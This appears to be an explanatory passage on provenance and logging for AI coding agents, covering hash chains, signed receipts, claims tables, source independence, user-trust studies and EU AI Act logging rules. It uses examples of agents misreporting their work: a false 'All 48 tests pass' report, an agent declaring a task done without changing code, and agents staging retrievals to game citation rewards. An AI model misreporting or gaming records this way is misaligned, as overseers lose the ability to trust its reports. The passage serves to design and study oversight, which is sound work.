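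Missing entries are harder to notice than wrong ones because they leave nothing to check. Numbering the entries helps, since a log that goes from 16 to 18 has an obvious gap. Recording the start and end of each command separately also helps, because a start without an end shows that something went wrong. Neither method catches an event that never reached the logging software. Detecting those events requires a separate count, such as the number of model calls on the provider's bill, which should match the number in the trace.

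### Logged, tamper-evident and attested traces

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent traces, use the term "trace assurance" for how well a record is protected against modification. It's useful to separate three levels:

- **Logged:** the software stores the trace, and anyone who can edit the storage can change it without leaving a sign.
- **Tamper-evident:** someone can still change the trace, but a later check will reveal the change.
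- **Attested:** a component outside the agent's control also signs evidence of which software wrote the trace and in what state that software was.

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. Each entry's hash covers its own text and the previous entry's hash. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, then

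h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Here is a chain for the login fix in which the agent's report is false. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:06, edited 12 lines of `session.py` | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:07, ran tests: 47 passed, 1 failed | 7c1e and entry 2 | b902 |
| 3 | 10:08, reported "All 48 tests pass" | b902 and entry 3 | 4fd8 |

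Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "48 passed" to match the report. A checker that recalculates the entry's hash will no longer get b902, so the change is visible. But the person could also replace b902 with the new hash and recalculate the hash of entry 3. The altered chain would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept a copy of 4fd8 elsewhere could detect the change.

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with the last hash kept elsewhere |
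|---|---|---|
| Someone changes entry 2 | Caught | Caught |
| Someone deletes entry 2 | Caught | Caught |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | Missed | Caught |
| Someone changes entry 2 and recalculates the later hashes | Missed | Caught |
| The software writes "48 passed" in entry 2 although no tests ran | Missed | Missed |
| The software never logs a failed test run | Missed | Missed |

In the last two cases, the record was false or incomplete from the start, and the chain preserves it unchanged, so tamper-evidence does not protect against false reports or omissions.

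Attestation can show that unmodified logging software wrote an entry, which rules out the possibility that an agent replaced the logger with its own program. But unmodified software can still receive false input, as in Steele's system for labelling cloud logs.

### Signatures and draft standards

A digital signature shows that whoever signed a text had a particular secret key. AgentDiff, a tool that records which agent wrote which code, signs its trace entries and includes a command to verify them. Users generate the key on their own computers. If the agent can read the key there, it can sign any entry, so the signature would not show whether the logging software or the agent wrote it.

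AIIR creates a signed receipt for each commit. Its makers plan a further level with a hash chain of the model's outputs, but this exists only in a draft profile for agent receipts. Until they build it, a receipt can protect the record of a commit without covering the run that led to it.

AIIR is designed to work with several general systems for recording how people make software. As AIIR describes them, SLSA covers how a program was built and from which source code, in-toto covers whether each step in a planned process was done correctly, and SCITT covers whether someone registered a claim in a tamper-evident log. None of the three was designed specifically for AI agents.

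SCITT is the closest thing to an internet standard for signed records. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has developed it through a series of Internet-Drafts, which the group can change or abandon. In the design, whoever makes a statement signs it and sends it to a separate service. The service adds the statement to a log that only grows and returns a receipt proving that the statement is in the log. Because the service is independent, it can do the job of the person who kept a copy of 4fd8.

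Registration does not make a statement true. An agent could sign "48 tests passed" without running them, and the service would issue a valid receipt. The receipt would at least stop the signer from later denying or quietly changing the statement, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible once the error is discovered.

Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces in the agent research they reviewed. They warn that their evidence on monitoring tools relies more on papers that weren't peer-reviewed than their evidence on citations does.

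### No benchmark for the whole chain

Tests of agents' records mostly check for one kind of failure at a time. For example, a citation benchmark may check whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether the agent retrieved the passage or whether anyone altered the trace.

Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance. They rated what each one covers and applied a fixed rule to the ratings, so other researchers can check the result entry by entry. But they found these works by following citations from 15 starting papers, so they could have missed a suitable benchmark outside that network.

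Measuring how often a whole record is right requires a test that follows the same claims through every link. Good results from testing the links separately don't show this.

Researchers could build such a test by planting faults in otherwise sound runs. In some runs of the login fix, they would falsify the report. In others, they would remove a failed test from the log, alter an entry afterwards, or swap the cited documentation for an older version. They would then count how many faults of each kind a checker found and how often it flagged runs with no fault.

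## What a record needs to contain

A record needs only the fields that help people check a claim, find where a fault began, correct earlier work when a source changes, or audit what an agent did. A record with every field that these tools offer would be too long to read.

### Choosing the fields

A reader may want to check a claim, such as that a library's timestamps are in UTC. For this, the record needs to contain the claim, the passage cited for it, the version of the source, a verdict on whether the passage supports the claim, and the name of whoever gave the verdict. A record of a forecast also needs the predicted event and, later, the outcome.

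To find a fault, a developer needs to know each step's input, output and code version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed another's work and inherited a task list with most steps ticked off and a folder with no changes in it. The agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, which matched the task list, but it hadn't modified any code. The developer could have caught this with the items that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping: the folder with any uncommitted changes, the logs, the test output and the version the agent started from.

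When a source changes, such as when the library's developers retract the documentation page, someone has to list every claim that cites it and every edit that relied on those claims. The record therefore needs an identifier for the page that stays the same across runs, and a saved copy or hash so that software can detect the change. Most items on the list will only be possible dependencies, because testing whether each claim depended on the page would take too much work.

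An auditor needs to know who gave the instruction, which agent and model acted, who approved any action that is hard to undo, and which entries are missing. Agent Evidence, a draft standard for records of agents' work, requires every missing fact to carry a label such as "unavailable", "redacted" or "not collected", and forbids software from counting it as a pass. The draft also keeps checks and approvals separate, because work can pass its tests without a person having accepted it.

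Several common fields serve none of the four uses. Token counts and response times help control costs but don't help anyone judge a claim. A single trust score for a whole report doesn't show which claim is weak. A confidence value with no defined event also serves none of them. Agent Evidence allows such values because its optional confidence field can hold a calibrated probability, a rubric score or a band.

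### The login fix in two tables

In these tables, "logged" means an instrumented link, "judged" an inferred link and "self-reported" a declared link. Version A is the code before the edit, and version B is the code after it.

| Claim | Source | Does the source support it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The cause is a time-zone error | Version A of `session.py` and the documentation page (self-reported) | In part, because nobody reproduced the fault (judged) | 70% that the fault disappears on a server set to UTC (self-reported) |
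| (b) The documentation says that timestamps are in UTC | The page's address and its text at 10:03 (logged), and the passage cited (self-reported) | Yes (judged) | None |
| (c) The agent changed 12 lines in one file | Versions A and B (logged) | Yes, by a line count (judged) | None |
| (d) All 48 tests pass | Output of the 10:07 test run on version B (logged) | Yes, and no tests disappeared (judged) | None |
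| (e) The agent is 90% confident that the bug is fixed | The 48 passing tests (self-reported) | Not by themselves (judged) | 90% that users who complained stay logged in for the full half hour, for two weeks (self-reported); outcome not yet known |

Claims (b), (c) and (d) have no confidence value because a reader can settle them in a minute.

The actions table needs fewer judgements, so the column headings can carry the marks.

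| Action (logged) | Input (logged) | Result (logged) | Reason (self-reported) | Claims it bears on (judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, opened `session.py` | File path | Version A | Users' complaints | (a), (c) |
| 10:03, fetched the documentation | Web address | Page text | To find the time zone of the expiry times | (a), (b) |
| 10:06, edited lines 40 to 51 | Version A | Version B | Claims (a) and (b) | (c), (e) |
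| 10:07, ran the tests | Exact command and version B | Full output | To check the edit | (d), (e) |
| 10:08, wrote the report | Everything above | The five claims | The developer's request | All |

The developer's instruction, the model's version and the session identifier apply to the whole run, so the record can list them once at the top. An action such as deleting data would also need a link to the user's message that approved it.

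If the library's developers now correct the page, a search from the 10:03 entry finds claims (a) and (b), then the 10:06 edit. The test result is still true, although it may matter less.

### Sources that copy each other

Readers tend to believe a claim more when several sources repeat it, but how much their confidence should rise depends on where those sources got the claim.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An equally reliable report from someone who checked independently multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second report is a copy of the first, it would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

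Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose an independent reporter would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, and there is an even chance the second reporter copied the first. The second report then agrees with the first 90% of the time if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

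| Second report | Multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Even chance of being a copy | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Certainly a copy | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Treating ten pages that repeat one forum answer as independent would give odds of over a million to one, when the right figure is still 4 to 1. A record should note where each source got its information, if known, so that readers can count origins instead of pages. It should also note when agents cite each other's reports or run on the same model, because their conclusions may not be independent either.

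### Designs that combine sources and confidence

*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) presents a working example built for intelligence analysts. It starts with PROV-O, a form of the PROV model that software can reason over, and adds a vocabulary called DIVE (Dynamic Information Validation and Explanation). With DIVE, a person or program can attach a likelihood and a confidence to a document, a step or another agent, and record which facts count for or against others. Software then passes these ratings along the links to the conclusion.

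Their demonstration concerns a fictional cargo ship, the Lady Ada, and the conclusion that it was in the United States. Three sources support that conclusion: the ship's own position signal, a news article and a social media post. An analyst can switch off any source or operation and see whether the conclusion still has support. Without the ship's signal, it still has the two written sources. If the analyst also switches off the program that picks out names in text, the conclusion loses its support, because both written sources went through that program, a shared dependency that a list of citations would not have shown.

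The rules for passing confidence along are cruder, since the analyst can only choose the minimum, maximum or average of the inputs. Two independent reports that would each make a claim 80% likely should together make it 94% likely, but all three rules give 80%, as if one report had copied the other. They also give 80% for a conclusion that depends on two independent facts, each 80% likely to be true, when the right answer is 64%. Friedman and colleagues recognise that independent reports should count for more and suggest adding Bayesian methods.

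The demonstration may also mix likelihood with confidence. In it, one person gives a document a confidence of 0.1 using the scale in ICD 203, a US intelligence directive that attaches numbers only to likelihood.

The design assumes that every program logs its work accurately and completely. Friedman and colleagues warn that otherwise the results become "unusable, or worse, misleading". Switching off a page also shows only which claims lose their recorded support, not what an agent would have written without the page.

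Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a much larger system, not yet built, that would trace claims across the web. Software would split documents into single claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and guess at missing links. It would score reliability at each level, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest. This would address the copying problem directly. The system would also treat AI output without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to trace.

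Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but warns that errors could accumulate when models judge one link after another. If a model judges each link correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 59% chance of judging all the links in a five-link chain correctly.

An agent may treat a finding from a retracted study as reliable because it came from a trusted database. Bondar (2026) calls this "semantic laundering" and, in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, proposes separating trust in the channel from trust in the content. An authority would certify organisations as sources in a particular field, such as pharmacology, much as web certificates confirm a site's identity but not the content of its pages. Each source would sign its answers, and a program between the agent and its tools would check the signature, log the exchange in a hash chain and reject anything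 that failed.

In the strictest version, an answer with a valid certificate receives the source's standing in its field, and any other answer receives none. This makes forgery difficult, but it partly brings back the error Bondar wants to remove, because each answer inherits the organisation's rating. Out-of-date documentation would pass if its publisher signed it. Bondar lists inaccurate sources among the things the design can't protect against.

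The draft also describes a loop in which an agent with write access saves its guess in a certified database, queries the database later and receives the guess back with a valid signature. Bondar's remedies include read-only access and giving no weight to anything the agent itself wrote. This was one person's Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, and it expired after six months, on 2 September 2026.

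### Do richer records make outputs more trustworthy?

The case for better records rests on four premises:

1. Readers can't check everything that an agent produces.
2. A record shows them where to look.
3. The record is accurate.
4. Readers use it.

If all four hold, people will catch errors that would otherwise get through.

The premise that time is limited is hard to dispute for long runs, though a developer can read all of a 12-line edit. Whether a record shows where to look depends on its form. A claims table can mark the diagnosis as only partly supported, but a raw trace with a thousand links has no such marks. Accuracy also varies by type of entry. Logged entries are fairly dependable, but automatic judges wrongly reject many good citations, and agents' confidence in their own patches barely distinguishes good patches from bad ones.

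User studies cast the most doubt on the last premise. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in its answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the links at random from other people's questions, though less than when the links were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Those who checked reported lower trust, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

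*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found similar behaviour on several commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

Showing people an AI's confidence has had mixed results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI showed high certainty, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose higher confidence scores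 meant lower accuracy. But they learned from repeated errors, and a developer who waits two weeks to see whether each fix holds will learn much more slowly.

Explanations can also make people surer without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's confidence before they saw an AI's prediction, after they saw it, and after they read an explanation. Average confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81, but the explanation did not improve accuracy further.

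*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to a claims table. Its interface splits a model's answer and the source papers into claims, matches the two sets, and marks unsupported claims and points the answer left out. In the test, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written texts about Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary links to source passages.

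| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell, but the differences in editing and confidence could have been due to chance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in a short session left people little attention for editing. They also measured editing by how many words people changed, not by whether the changes were right. Someone who used PaperTrail to correct one false number would score almost the same as someone who did nothing, so the study doesn't show whether the interface helped people fix errors.

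Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong answers when given sources they could verify. One difference may be how hard the sources were to check, since *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking it takes a lot of effort.

AI agents are no better at checking what they read. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether coding assistants verify software packages before installing them. When a package carried a trust signal, the assistants took a step to verify it in 8 of 1,344 trials. Without a signal, they did so in none of 384 trials.

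A record can catch errors even if most readers never open it, as long as some person or program acts on it. For example, ordinary software could refuse to merge code if the latest test output is from an older version, and could send any claim marked "not supported" to a person.

### Costs and side effects

Judging a claim costs much more than logging an entry. Forethought estimated the cost of a related tool that would check every sentence a person reads for misleading rhetoric and misused citations. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, checking an hour's reading would take 3 million tokens and cost anywhere from $1 to hundreds of dollars at December 2025 prices. That is too much for everything a person reads, but at the same rate, judging the five claims in the login report would cost between one cent and a dollar or two. A team can therefore log every run and pay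 for judgements only where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Privacy is a harder problem. A coding agent may open a settings file that contains a database password, and the stored session will contain the password too, along with any customer data the agent read. Storing hashes instead of text helps, but an attacker can recover a phone number or a weak password from its hash by trying every likely value. Software should remove known secrets before it stores anything and limit who can read the rest. Agent Evidence requires a note of what was removed and why, which keeps the links between claims and sources intact. Removing data will still make some checks impossible, and Wang and colleagues list privacy-preserving auditing among the field's unsolved problems.

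People can also trust a record more than they should. *ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that makes coding agents follow a user's rules and displays evidence that they did. One participant, who normally checked an agent's work in several stages, stopped doing so after seeing every rule pass. Another said that with such proof "you don't have to look inside the codebase". This is reasonable if the rules cover everything that matters, but a user's rules rarely do. A display that first shows what nobody checked should do less harm than a row of green ticks. PaperTrail's lower trust scores suggest that such a display makes people more cautious, though there is less reason to think it changes what they do.

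Finally, agents may learn to produce records that look good but mislead. If developers reward agents for well-sourced reports, an agent could open a page just before citing it. The log would correctly show a retrieval, even though the claim came from memory. Developers can reduce this incentive by rewarding outcomes the agent can't stage, such as results on hidden tests, and by rerunning a random sample of tasks with the cited source altered. They could also leave the quality of the record out of the reward, but then agents would have less reason to cite carefully.

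### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and safety components of products covered by Annex I. An agent that repairs a website's login page would not normally be classed as high-risk.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

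Companies that supply these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to override this period.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set new dates for them, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

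| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Companies also lack final technical standards. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was still at an earlier stage.

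The Act requires something close to the actions table. Article 12 doesn't mention whether a source supports a claim or how confident the system was. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full log of inputs, outputs and tool calls would fall short when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording who had authority at each point, when a person reviewed the work, and who made the final decision. Courts and regulators have yet to test this interpretation of the law.

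The six-month minimum for keeping logs gives an auditor time to investigate a recent incident, but a developer who traces a fault to a year-old change may find that the company has already deleted the log.
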